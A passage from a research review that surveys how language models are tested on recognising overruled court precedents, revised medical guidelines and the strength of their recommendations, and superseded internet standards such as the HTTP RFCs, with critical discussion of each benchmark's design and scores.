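Small models do very well on this test. In *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM*, Belew (2025) fine-tuned four versions of BERT, an early language model with 110 million parameters, on 2,000 of the sentences and tested them on the other 400. All four scored 0.96 or 0.97 on F1, which combines the share of overruling sentences a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. One of the four had been trained on no legal text before the fine-tuning.

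These scores show little, because few random sentences from case law are about precedent. Belew reproduces one sentence of each kind. In the first, a court says it will "disapprove the decisions of the fourth district". The second reports that a vehicle search turned up a syringe in a purse. A model can tell them apart by vocabulary alone. It rarely has to distinguish a sentence that overrules a case from one that only criticises it, and it never has to identify the case that has lost authority. *When Does Pretraining Help?* (2021), which reported early results on the dataset, suggested that existing legal language tasks were too easy to show the benefit of training on legal text.

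Overruling sentences are also far rarer in real opinions. Thayer and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1% of cases overrule an earlier one, usually in a single sentence. If an average opinion has 200 sentences, at most about one sentence in 20,000 overrules anything. A model that wrongly flagged 2% of ordinary sentences would raise about 400 false alarms for every real overruling.

### Whole Supreme Court opinions

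In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) gave models whole opinions instead. They took 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases from the *Constitution Annotated*, an official commentary that lists the decisions the Court has overruled. The list includes a pair only if a majority of the Court explicitly said it was overruling the earlier case. The median opinion was about 17,600 words long, including concurrences and dissents.

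The models got the text of the later opinion and one of three questions. The first asked which case or cases it had overruled. The second named the earlier case and asked whether the later one had overruled it, with "true", "false" and "unknown" as the possible answers. The third asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, which is impossible. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the five models, all from 2025.

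| Model | Names the overruled case | Confirms a real overruling | Rejects an impossible one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 | 42 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 71 | 75 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 6 | 63 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2 | 1 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 | 12 | 92 |

On the first question, a model had to name every case the Court had overruled. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two, so an answer that named only one counted as wrong. Some models made worse errors, naming a case that the opinion only mentioned or one that was not in the opinion at all.

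Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named the overruled case 173 times when it had to find the name itself. On the second question, which supplied the name, it confirmed the overruling only 100 times and answered "unknown" 131 times. In at least 68 pairs, it named the overruled case but did not confirm that the Court had overruled it. Poor reading comprehension can't explain those answers, so the model's 42% score probably understates what it could find in the text. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only 3 times but "false" 55 times, and a lawyer who trusted those "false" answers would have kept relying on overruled precedents.

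Zhang and colleagues conclude from the perfect scores on the third question that the models use shallow shortcuts. A model only has to compare the years to reject the claim that a 1987 case overruled a 1991 case. The design allows an even simpler shortcut, because the right answer is always "true" for the second question and always "false" for the third. None of the pairs includes a later case that criticises an earlier one without overruling it, so the study can't show how often the models would call a weakened precedent overruled. That mistake could lead a trial judge to disregard a case that still binds her.

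The models did worse on older cases. GPT-5 named the overruled case in 127 of 154 pairs where the later decision dated from 1954 or after, in 35 of 65 from 1882 to 1953, and in 6 of 17 from before that. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell much less, from 75% in the newest group to 65% in the oldest, and with 17 old pairs that difference could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to archaic legal language and to training data that is mostly modern. Memory could also explain it, since a model that has read many times that *Payne* overruled *Booth v. Maryland* may answer without using the opinion. Zhang and colleagues supplied the opinion with every question, so their scores don't show whether a model used it or remembered the answer.

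Some answers had a case overruling a later one, which is impossible. Asked which case *Garland v. Washington* (1914) had overruled, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite named *Miles v. Graham*, which the Court decided in 1925. The same model rejected 92% of the impossible overrulings when the third question asked about them directly. Zhang and colleagues infer that models can apply the rule about dates when a question raises it but fail to apply it while searching a long text. This is plausible, but they give only one example and do not count such answers.

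### Decisions that courts have weakened

Citators also record treatment that falls short of overruling, but a 2018 study by Paul Hellyer in the *Law Library Journal* found many of their labels wrong, so they may be an unreliable answer key for a test. Hellyer examined 357 pairs of cases in which the later case cited the earlier one and at least one of three commercial citators had labelled the treatment negative. Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatment, and BCite more than two-thirds. All three labelled the treatment negative in only 53 of the 357 pairs, according to beSpacific's *Is it a “Good” Case?*. Niedringhaus (2019), reviewing the study, quotes Hellyer's conclusion that a lawyer's results "depend mainly on which citator you happen to be using". Hellyer's sample left out any negative treatment that all three services had missed, so the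 real error rates may be higher.

Demir and Canbaz therefore used Hellyer's corrected labels as the right answers for their benchmark. They dropped pairs on which he thought experts could reasonably disagree and pairs whose later opinion they could not find in a free online archive, which left 239 pairs. In the easier version of the task, a model chooses among five broad labels: invalidated, criticised or questioned, limited or distinguished, conflict noted, and neutral. The harder version splits the four negative labels into sixteen, such as "questioned by" and "declined to extend by". Hellyer accepted more than one narrow label for 46 pairs, and Demir and Canbaz counted any of those labels as correct.

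Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the broad labels, with 79.1%, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did best on the narrow ones, with 67.7%. The other two models were Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Newer models have since overtaken all four. Adding three worked examples to the prompt often made the answers worse, and cut Qwen3's accuracy on the broad labels from 69% to 53%.

These figures look less impressive given that most of the pairs in the dataset are labelled "limited or distinguished". A program that always gave that answer would score 65%. The best model scored 14 points above that baseline, and Qwen3 with examples scored below it.

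The most important label for deciding which sources still bind is "invalidated", which covers precedents that a court has overruled, reversed or otherwise deprived of force. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave this label to 21 of the 30 pairs that carried it, a recall of 0.70. Some of the 9 misses may be less serious than they look, because a pair could carry two acceptable labels and the model could give only one. If a pair was labelled both "invalidated" and "criticised" and the model chose "criticised", that counted as a miss here. Gemini called 25 pairs invalidated in total, and 4 of them did not carry the label. GPT-5-mini, working with the narrow labels, recognised 13 of 18 opinions reporting that some court had overruled the precedent, but only 2 of the 6 labelled as overruling it themselves. These rates are rough because there are so few cases.

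Accuracy treats all wrong answers alike, although it is much worse to call an overruled case neutral than to confuse "criticised" with "questioned". Demir and Canbaz therefore ranked the broad labels by severity:

- 5: invalidated
- 4: criticised or questioned
- 3: limited or distinguished
- 2: conflict noted
- 1: neutral

A model's error on a pair is the number of steps between its label and the right one, and its average severity error is the mean over all pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest average, 0.39. It was wrong on about a fifth of the pairs, so its mistakes were nearly two steps off on average. On the narrow labels, GPT-5-mini gave more correct answers than Gemini 2.5 Flash but had a higher average severity error, 0.43 against 0.38.

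The scale does not reflect what matters to a trial judge, who can still be bound by a criticised precedent but not by an overruled one. The step from 5 to 4 therefore matters most, yet a model that makes this mistake loses one point, the same as for confusing criticism with a mere distinction. Treating an overruled precedent as good law also carries the same penalty as treating a good one as overruled, although the first error can lose a case and the second may only cause someone to overlook a useful authority.

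The dataset has only ten neutral citations because it comes from pairs that a citator had flagged. All ten are false alarms that Hellyer corrected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified five of them correctly. In one of its errors, it classified *Kail v. Heckler*, a 1984 decision, as narrowed by a later court that had only corrected a party's exaggerated reading of it. Most of the citations in a brief would be neutral, and the benchmark gives almost no evidence of how many of those a tool that checked every citation would wrongly flag.

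It is also unclear how much the models had to read. In describing the experiment, Demir and Canbaz write that each prompt contained only the paragraphs discussing the earlier case, but in discussing its limitations, they write that each contained the full opinion, about 7,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average. If the prompts contained only those paragraphs, the researchers had already done the searching that the models in the Supreme Court study had to do themselves.

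### Citations to distinguished and criticised cases

Lawyers also need to check whether a case supports the sentence that cites it. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered some of the citations in paragraphs from real court opinions and briefs, then asked models whether each cited source supported the claim. The newest of the fourteen model configurations he tested, such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from early 2026. The models caught 93% to 100% of the citations he had replaced with an unrelated case, but when he changed only the page number, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page, its answer included a false claim that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something about two-thirds of the time.

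Verma also built four small diagnostic sets around distinguished and criticised cases. Two contain correct citations to cases that distinguish or criticise another case, or are distinguished or criticised by one. For the other two, he took paragraphs that correctly cited a case and replaced the citation with an authority which that case distinguished or criticised. The substitute is closely related to the subject but does not support the claim. The table shows the percentages for four of the models with the ordinary prompt.

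| Model | Wrongly rejects correct citation: distinguished | Wrongly rejects correct citation: criticised | Catches substitute: distinguished | Catches substitute: criticised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74 | 76 | 100 | 95 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 11 | 12 | 97 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 0 | 74 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 91 | 81 |

GPT-4o caught nearly all the substitutes because it rejected nearly everything. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better, catching most of the substitutes with no false alarms. Verma's figures give little support to his suggestion that substitutions of this kind may be even harder to detect than wrong page numbers. In court opinions, every model caught a larger share of the substitutes than of the wrong page numbers, though the results for briefs were mixed. Each set has only 17 to 37 items, so one answer can move a score by as much as six percentage points.

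The models usually caught more substitutes when a stricter prompt told them to check that the cited text itself supported the claim. But the stricter prompt also made some models reject too many correct citations. In the criticised set, the share of correct citations that Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected rose from 6% to 44%.

All of this required a model only to compare a claim with a text, not to recognise that one case had distinguished or criticised another. A criticised case can still support a claim. Verma acknowledges that lawyers also ask whether an authority is binding and whether later decisions have upheld or overruled it, which his yes-or-no question does not capture.

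### Finding the right text and the right court

In all these tests, the researchers had already found the relevant document. The text of a 1998 opinion usually doesn't show that a court overruled it in 2024, because the overruling is in the later opinion. *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o without supplying any opinions. The model received everyday statements of law and a list of Supreme Court case names, and had to say whether each statement was supported, refuted or based on an overruled decision. It was right 60.0% of the time from memory and 57.4% with web search. Always answering "supported" would have scored 56%, since 280 of the 500 test statements were supported. GPT-4o is now an old model, and only 43 of the statements rested on overruled decisions, so the result is weak evidence of how well current models would do on such statements.

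More basically, the tests leave out the forum. In the terms of Di Florio and colleagues, they check whether a precedent has lost its force, but not whether the court that decided it has binding authority over the court now deciding a case. A disagreement between the model and the answer key in Demir and Canbaz's benchmark shows why this matters. In 1990 a bankruptcy court in Illinois refused to follow *In re Matthews*, a 1984 decision of the Ninth Circuit, and complained of its "unintended and inequitable results". The model labelled the case as criticised, while the answer key labelled it as not followed. Demir and Canbaz reasonably think both labels are defensible. But Illinois is outside the Ninth Circuit, so the bankruptcy court never had to follow *Matthews*, and its refusal could not free a court in California from following it. A model could give either label without knowing where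 *Matthews* is binding.

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, argue that existing measures often fail to check whether a source is binding, persuasive or negatively treated. They would score each important claim in an answer against its source and its legal context, including the forum, the date and the stage of the case. In their main example, a person who has lost a federal lawsuit against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. A model that cited the real rule setting a 30-day limit would pass a check for invented sources, but the limit is 60 days when a federal agency is a party. They also propose changing the forum or date while leaving the same source in view, to show whether a model's answer depends on the source's status. They have not yet run this test on a model, and their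 pilot scored 18 answers they wrote themselves.

Chinese benchmarks come closer to testing rank. In *LexAgentHallu*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) include a category called "hierarchy error" for cases where a system confuses the rank of two legal sources. They tested agents (systems that search and reason in several steps) on 3,414 questions about Chinese law. The best agent, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, made at least one error of some kind in 89% of its attempts. That figure is high partly because the researchers kept a closed-ended question only if six other models had failed it on every try. Their headline rates combine hierarchy errors with many other kinds, but they report that hierarchy errors occurred together with confusion between legal doctrines about seven times as often as expected by chance. They also say that the benchmark does not cover the distinction between binding and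 persuasive precedent in common-law systems.

*Legal-R1* (2026), a search system for Chinese law, gives cases an authority score of 1.1, 1.05 or 1.0 according to the level of the court that decided them. This may be a sensible way to order search results, but a court's rank is not the same as its power to bind, and the score stays the same whichever court is hearing the new case.

### Results from newer models

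Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the 236 Supreme Court pairs or the treatment benchmark with models from the second half of 2026. The scores above therefore describe models from 2025 and early 2026, and current models may well do better. Broader tests offer only indirect evidence. Claude Fable 5 led LegalBench, a large collection of legal reasoning tasks, with 88.6% in October 2026, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), but an overall score does not show how a model handles overruled cases. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, which lets models search for sources themselves, provides more information about how models handle different courts. Every model tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 6 to 17 points lower on questions that required combining law from several jurisdictions, courts or legal regimes. Such questions may also be harder for other reasons, so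 the gap does not measure errors about which court binds which.

*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) reports a November 2026 experiment on how past decisions influence newer models, though not in court cases. Seven models decided requests under written rules after seeing similar past cases. Four tended to follow the recorded outcomes of close matches, and DeepSeek's model did so even when told not to rely on them. The researchers found no such tendency in Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol. But when they removed the outcomes, leaving only the facts, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests after seeing cases that deserved approval than after seeing cases that deserved denial, which no doctrine of precedent would justify. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol may have been right to disregard the outcomes, since the past decisions came from no court and the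 written rules governed the requests. The experiment did not test whether they would follow a binding outcome.

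## Tests on revised medical guidelines and the strength of their advice

Medical societies revise their advice by publishing a new edition of a guideline, in which some recommendations change, some disappear and others stay the same. They seldom overrule a recommendation openly, the way a court overrules a case, so doctors have to work out what is different. Doctors also have to notice how strong each recommendation is, because a weak one leaves much of the choice to them and their patients. Researchers have tested language models on both tasks, mostly in separate experiments.

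### One revision under three conditions

In March 2024 the World Health Organization (WHO) replaced its 2015 guideline on chronic hepatitis B, a viral infection of the liver. The old edition recommended antiviral drugs for adults with raised levels of the liver enzyme ALT if they had more than 20,000 international units of viral DNA per millilitre of blood. The new edition lowered that threshold to 2,000 and included adolescents from the age of 12. A 36-year-old man with raised ALT and a viral count of 3,000 meets only the new threshold.

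*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on revisions like this one under three conditions. In the closed-book condition, a model would get only the topic, here when to start treatment based on viral DNA and ALT, and would have to give current advice from memory. In the prior-only condition, it would also get the 2015 recommendation with its year, but no sign that WHO had issued a new edition. In the full-evidence condition, it would get the 2015 recommendation, supporting passages from the 2024 guideline and an instruction to update the old advice.

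The wrong answer 20,000 would reflect a different failure in each condition. In the closed-book condition, the model may never have read the new edition, or may have read about the old one far more often. In the prior-only condition, it may have learned the new threshold in training but copied the old one from the prompt. In the full-evidence condition, it would have kept the old rule even though the prompt included the replacement.

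An answer can also be partly right, so Zeng and colleagues score three things. An answer recognises the revision if it reflects the direction of the change, is clinically correct if it is consistent with the new recommendation, and fully incorporates the revision if it includes every clinically important part. Suppose a model writes that doctors should treat adults with raised ALT once viral DNA exceeds 2,000. This answer recognises the revision and gives the right advice for the 36-year-old, but it leaves out adolescents, so a doctor who relied on it might not treat a 14-year-old with the same test results.

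### Supplying the new guideline

The case of the 36-year-old comes from *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* (Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote five cases on which the 2015 and 2024 WHO guidelines differed and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-4 within a week of the new edition's release. GPT-4 answered each case from memory, then again with the complete 2024 guideline attached. Seven doctors judged whether the answers agreed with the new guideline. Agreement rose from 51% to 91%, or from 18 to 32 of 35 judgements.

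Surprisingly, in about half of their judgements, doctors said GPT-4's answer matched the new guideline even when the model had not been given it and had almost certainly never seen it. Some answers could have satisfied both editions. For example, both listed the drug entecavir for a patient with osteoporosis and poor kidney function. GPT-4 may also have drawn on advice from European liver specialists, who were already using a threshold of 2,000 before WHO adopted it. The doctors also often disagreed about whether an answer matched the guideline.

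The experiment was small, and GPT-4 is now a very old model. Siepmann and colleagues also asked both versions of each question in the same chat, so the first answer could have influenced the second. But a larger study from the same year had similar results. In *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025) wrote 130 questions on thirteen American neurology guidelines and asked each one four times. GPT-4o gave fully correct answers 60% of the time from memory and 87% when it could search a store of those guidelines. One of the errors from memory came from relying on a 2010 protocol for diagnosing brain death, which no longer matches current guidance. The store contained only the guidelines that the questions covered, so GPT-4o didn't have to choose between editions when it searched there.

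### What models leave out when they update advice

Zeng and colleagues ran a much larger test of what models do with new text. Their benchmark, ChronoEvo, contains 1,709 revised recommendations from 308 pairs of successive guideline editions. The main scores all come from the full-evidence condition, in which the model already has the relevant passages. The table gives the percentages for five of the fourteen models.

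| Model | Recognises the revision | Clinically correct | Fully incorporates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 91.6 | 77.9 |
| Phi-4 | 93.9 | 84.6 | 67.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1 | 82.6 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8 | 80.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4 | 74.0 | 50.7 |

Every model recognised far more revisions than it fully incorporated. The gap was 20 percentage points even for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, which newer models had overtaken by December 2026. Training on medical text did not close the gap. MedGemma, Google's medical model, fully incorporated fewer revisions than Phi-4, a smaller general-purpose model from Microsoft.

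These failures rarely involved following the superseded guideline. Qwen3 4B, the small model that Zeng and colleagues studied most closely, gave incomplete answers 41.5% of the time, but only 5.9% of its answers retained outdated content. Much more often, it left out part of the new rule, such as a condition on who qualifies or a detail of the dose. When the researchers explicitly told it to put the new evidence ahead of the old advice, the share of answers with outdated content fell to 4.3%. The share that fully incorporated the new rule rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, a difference that could easily be chance.

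Some of the gap may reflect brevity, because the prompt asked for a direct and concise recommendation while the scoring penalised any important omission. Longer recommendations were also harder to incorporate fully, as one would expect if models were trimming. But when two surgeons checked 300 of Qwen3 4B's answers, they judged 144 incomplete and considered 61 of those clinically incorrect. The sample included extra cases of some kinds of revision, such as replacements and changes in strength, so these proportions do not apply to the whole benchmark.

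Outdated content survived most often when a panel had changed only how strongly it recommended something or how certain it was of the evidence. It appeared in 10.7% of Qwen3 4B's answers about such changes, against 3.0% of its answers about new recommendations. The comparison is a little unfair because a new recommendation usually has no old version to repeat. The rate was also high when a panel widened the eligible population (10.6%) or narrowed it (9.2%). In all these cases, the treatment can stay the same while a few words around it change, so a model that attends mainly to the drug's name could easily miss the revision.

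GPT-5 extracted the revisions from the guidelines, checked them and graded the answers, so its mistakes could have affected every stage. The surgeons usually agreed with its grades but were somewhat stricter, judging that 52% of the 300 answers fully incorporated the revision, compared with 57% under GPT-5's grading.

### Current and outdated answers from memory

A separate benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, tests models' recall of guidelines without giving them the text. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, used language models to find 721 differences between current guidelines and older editions and to write an exam question about each. One option follows the current guideline, another the older one, and two are plausible but match neither. A model can also answer that it does not know.

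GPT-5 chose the current answer 71% of the time, the outdated one 15% of the time, and one of the two unrelated wrong answers only 3% of the time. So when it picked a wrong treatment or test, it was usually one that had once been right. Llama 3.1 8B chose the outdated answer 25% of the time and an unrelated one 14% of the time, which suggests that it often didn't know either edition of the guidelines. GPT-4o chose the outdated answer only 8% of the time, but it said it didn't know in 37% of cases.

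Guan and colleagues found that models were most accurate on old guidelines and gradually less accurate on newer ones, with no sharp drop at the date when developers stopped collecting training text. Accuracy was already declining for guidelines published well before that date. A plausible explanation is that other authors take years to cite and discuss a new guideline, so a recent edition appears in far fewer training documents than one that has been in use for a decade.

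The next experiment changed only the year in the question. The patient and the answer options stayed the same, so a model could get both versions right only by using the date. In one example, a 45-year-old Korean woman has diabetes, a fatty liver, a large waist and a body mass index of 24.2. Under the Korean obesity society's 2022 guideline, she is not obese because her index is below 25. Under the 2024 guideline, she is diagnosed with clinical obesity because of her waist measurement and illnesses.

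Most models were only 25% to 54% as accurate on questions about the older edition as on questions about the current one. In one run, GPT-5 scored 80% on the current guidelines and 38% on the older ones. Guan and colleagues suggest that training may cause models to forget earlier medical knowledge. The models may also have learned to give up-to-date advice whatever year the question mentions, which would usually be safer for patients. But this would be a serious fault in a malpractice case, where a lawyer might need to know what the guideline advised on the day of the treatment.

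Guan and colleagues also looked for the date at which each model switched from the old recommendation to the new one. They presented both as statements and, for every year from 2000 to 2026, asked whether the model agreed with each "according to the most recent guideline". GPT-5 switched at the right time for about 4% of the guidelines (2 of 55, judging by the percentages). For 78%, its answers fit none of the patterns the researchers had defined. This test is probably too harsh because, as they describe it, a model should accept the older statement for every year before the update. That includes years before the society had published any guideline on the subject, when a well-informed model would reject the statement or say that it did not know.

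Search tools helped only some of the time. With ToolUniverse, a collection of biomedical tools, GPT-5 improved from 38% to 52% on the older guidelines and from 80% to 85% on the current ones. With another system, Biomni, GPT-5's score on the current guidelines fell slightly. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the model had found the right guideline along with several other documents, and they attribute the wrong answer to conflict between these sources.

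### Revisions that nobody points out

In each of these tests, the prompt helps the model find the right edition. Zeng and colleagues supplied passages from the new guideline and told the models to update the old advice. Siepmann and colleagues attached the 2024 document, and the exam questions in TempoMed-Bench name the guideline and its year. A doctor who pastes in the 2015 hepatitis rule and asks whether her patient qualifies gives the model no such help, and may not know that any is needed.

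The prior-only condition in ChronoEvo is closest to her situation, because the model is given an old recommendation without being told that a newer edition exists. But the prompt still specifies advice under current guidance, which is a clue that the supplied text may be out of date. A more realistic test would attach an old guideline to a routine question and count how often the model mentions, without being asked, that the guideline has a successor. Other experiments have found that an outdated medical document can make a model get an answer wrong that it would otherwise have got right, so failing to mention the successor could lead to harm.

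A good test would also need guidelines that have not changed. ChronoEvo and TempoMed-Bench consist entirely of revised recommendations, just as every case in the Supreme Court study had lost its force. A model that always assumed a rule had changed would not be penalized for it on either benchmark, but in a clinic it might reject good advice because the document was five years old.

### Weak recommendations restated as firm ones

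TempoMed-Bench is of little use for studying changes in the strength of advice. Under its instructions for checking each difference, a change in strength alone is not substantive, so the checking model was supposed to score it lower than a change of treatment. But a doctor may need to act differently when a panel moves from "we recommend" to "we suggest", even if the treatment is the same.

Maida and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.2 conveys that difference. In December 2025 they wrote a short case for each of 59 statements from European guidelines on colorectal disease and asked the model for the most appropriate management under current guidelines. Three specialists then judged whether each answer matched the guideline's content and whether its wording suited the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence.

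The content matched in 54 of the 59 answers, but the wording was suitable in only 44. Nearly all the difference came from weak recommendations, where GPT-5 gave the right content in 14 of 15 answers but suitable wording in only 5. It might tell a doctor that she "should" do something the panel had only suggested, and the specialists counted "should" and "must" as too firm for weak recommendations. In an ISO standard, "should" marks advice that an engineer may depart from, so a model has to learn what the word means in each field.

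Poor evidence seems to have caused GPT-5 less trouble with wording than weak recommendations did. Its wording was suitable for 38 of the 44 strong recommendations, including 31 of the 34 based on high- or moderate-quality evidence. By subtraction, it was suitable for 7 of the 10 based on low-quality evidence. The comparison is rough because these groups are small, and the published subtotals for wording do not quite add up to the overall figure. But the pattern makes sense, since firm wording suits a strong recommendation even when the evidence is poor.

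The specialists knew the strength of each recommendation when they judged the wording, which could have influenced their judgments. They also saw only one answer to each question. In a second prompt, Maida and colleagues told GPT-5 to consider the recommendation's strength and the evidence, and to word its answer accordingly. The number of suitable answers rose from 44 to 56.

Only three answers still failed with this instruction, so GPT-5 must have worded at least 41 of the 44 strong recommendations suitably, even if all three failures were among them. This suggests that the instruction did not simply make GPT-5 hedge everything, provided the specialists would have marked down a strong recommendation that sounded too timid. Their definition of calibration covers that mistake, although their examples are all of wording that is too firm. If they did apply it both ways, GPT-5 could often tell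 how strong a recommendation was but left this out unless asked.

### Two readings of the heart guideline results

The American Heart Association also gives each recommendation two grades. The class shows the recommendation's strength, with 1 for strong, 2a for moderate, 2b for weak and 3 for treatments that do no good or cause harm. The level shows the quality of the evidence, from A for several randomised trials or pooled analyses of them down to C for limited data or expert opinion.

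In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, Wang and Chen (2026) asked models whether evidence supported each of about 2,580 of these recommendations. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "unknown". GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024, matched the answer key 94% of the time. Of its 158 errors, 115 were on class 2b recommendations. Grouped by level of evidence, 101 of the errors were on recommendations based on limited data or expert opinion, and only 3 were on level A recommendations.

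Wang and Chen think the model's uncertainty mirrors the uncertainty in the evidence. The direction of the errors fits this, since the key was "yes" for all 158 and GPT-4o-mini answered "unknown" to 132 and "no" to 26. Some of these answers look better than the key's. In one case, the guideline described the effectiveness of tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, as "not well established" for a type of stroke. GPT-4o-mini answered that evidence did not support the recommendation, and the researchers counted this as an error.

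The 94% is therefore not very informative. The published figures imply that nearly all the right answers were "yes", so a program that always answered "yes" would have done at least as well without taking the strength of the advice into account.

On the other reading, the model reduces a graded scale to a few crude categories. A class 2b recommendation is still advice, and the doctor loses it if a panel says that a treatment may be reasonable but a model reports that its value is unknown, just as she is misled when GPT-5 turns a suggestion into a "should". In another error, GPT-4o-mini answered "unknown" about opening blocked heart arteries with a catheter to improve survival in certain patients, although the guideline conditionally supported the procedure. The answer format encouraged such mistakes because it had no option for weak support.

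Wang and Chen also asked for ratings from one to five. The average evidence rating fell from just above 4.1 for level A to between 3.6 and 3.8 for level C. Class 2b recommendations got the lowest ratings for strength, at about 3.6. The ratings fell in roughly the right order, so the model could tell stronger from weaker to some extent. But the best and weakest evidence were only about half a point apart, and a doctor would learn very little from a single rating of 3.8. The model could also have inferred strength from the wording of the recommendation, since the association typically writes "is reasonable" for class 2a and "may be reasonable" for class 2b.

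On another part of the benchmark, the same model was overconfident. Wang and Chen used systematic reviews to write questions that the model had to answer from memory. The right answer to 1,054 of them was that there was no evidence either way, but GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" to 622 of these. GPT-5 did somewhat better but still answered only 37% of them correctly. When asked to rate the quality of a review's evidence, GPT-4o-mini was right 32% of the time and GPT-5 39%. In one answer, GPT-5 noted that nobody had run a randomised trial of a shoulder operation for muscular dystrophy, then concluded that the operation improved arm function.

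GPT-4o-mini was too doubtful about weak recommendations it was shown and too confident when it had to recall gaps in the evidence, so neither reading fits all the results. The wording of a recommendation gives a model clues to its strength, while a question about a treatment's benefits may prompt a confident answer whatever the evidence. GPT-4o-mini is also far behind current models. Wang and Chen found similar patterns across evidence grades in Claude 4.5 and DeepSeek-v3, but newer models have overtaken those too.

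### Recording source, certainty and strength separately

Neither study fully separates the strength of a recommendation from the quality of its evidence. Maida and colleagues judged whether the wording suited both together. Wang and Chen counted errors by class of recommendation and by level of evidence, but did not report how many of the class 2b errors also involved poor evidence. If weak recommendations usually rest on poor evidence, a model could be responding to either.

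*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) describes Med Evidence Bench, a set of 1,536 questions and cases in Chinese that records the information such an analysis would need. Doctors broke each expected answer into criteria and linked every medical claim to a particular passage in a particular version of a source. They sorted the sources into three tiers: current evidence-based guidelines and regulators' safety documents at the top, expert consensus statements in the middle, and textbooks and hospital procedures at the bottom. The benchmark stores the source's tier, the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation in separate fields, and the researchers did not let a program infer one from another.

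A top-tier source can contain weak advice. A national guideline may suggest a treatment on the basis of two small studies, and a system that inferred strength from the source's standing would present the suggestion as firm. Inferring strength from the certainty of the evidence would also cause errors, because panels sometimes make strong recommendations on low-quality evidence. The records also include the region, the version and the patients to whom the advice applies, so they cover several of the things a source's status depends on.

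Zhao and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenEvidence, a system built for doctors. On multiple-choice questions about named guidelines, the models got between 311 and 318 of 319 right. These scores look much better than GPT-5's results on TempoMed-Bench. Newer models may have improved, but the questions may also be easier, since only some of them included an outdated recommendation among the wrong options.

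Scores fell when the models had to interpret a real patient's laboratory report. They earned 77% of the available points for identifying the relevant findings, but only 17% for matching them to the right evidence and 16% for recommending what to do next. The evidence score understates how well they did, because it required them to state the rule and name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, though they were asked only to interpret the case. They scored 37% for applying the evidence, so they sometimes used the right rule without citing it.

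When a guideline changes, the links between criteria and sources should let Zhao and colleagues find and recheck every criterion that relied on the old version, but they have not yet tried this with a real revision. Their main results break scores down by task, stage of reasoning and disease, but not by strength of recommendation, so the benchmark has not yet shown whether current models still turn weak advice into firm advice.

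## Tests on building codes, technical standards and software versions

Publishers of technical standards usually record which document replaces which, so readers don't have to work it out from later texts, as lawyers and doctors often do. But the record is separate from the old document, so it isn't available to a reader or model that has only the old text.

### How internet standards record replacement

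The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical rules, publishes them as numbered documents called RFCs ("requests for comments"). Nobody edits an RFC after publication. To change one, engineers publish another with a new number and one of two labels at the top. "Obsoletes" means the new document replaces the old one. "Updates" means it amends or adds to the old one, which otherwise stays in force. A public index marks the older document as "obsoleted by" or "updated by" the newer one.

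HTTP, the set of rules by which browsers and web servers exchange pages, has a typical chain of replaced standards. RFC 2616 defined version 1.1 in June 1999. RFCs 7230 to 7235 replaced it in June 2014, and three more documents replaced those in June 2022.

| Document from 2014 | Subject | Obsoleted in 2022 by |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 7230 | Message format and connections | RFC 9110 and RFC 9112 |
| RFC 7231, 7232, 7233 and 7235 | Meaning of requests and responses, including authentication | RFC 9110 |
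| RFC 7234 | Caching | RFC 9111 |

The index entry for RFC 2616 lists the six documents that replaced it in 2014, but those are obsolete too. A reader must follow the links until they reach documents that nothing has replaced, and then choose among them by subject, such as caching or message format.

An "updates" link needs different treatment from an "obsoletes" link. RFC 6585 updated RFC 2616 in 2012 by adding several status codes, including 429, which a server sends to a client that has made too many requests. RFC 6585 is still current even though RFC 2616 is now obsolete, and servers still send 429. A program that discarded every document linked to an obsolete one would lose a current rule.

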